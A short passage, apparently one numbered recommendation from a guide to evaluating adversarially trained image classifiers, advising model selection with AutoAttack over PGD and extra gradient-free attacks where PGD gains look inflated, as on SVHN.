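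5. Use PGD during training to shortlist checkpoints, but choose among them and among the strengths by running AutoAttack on the validation set. If a setting gains much more under PGD than under AutoAttack, as on SVHN, add a gradient-free attack and many restarts before accepting it.
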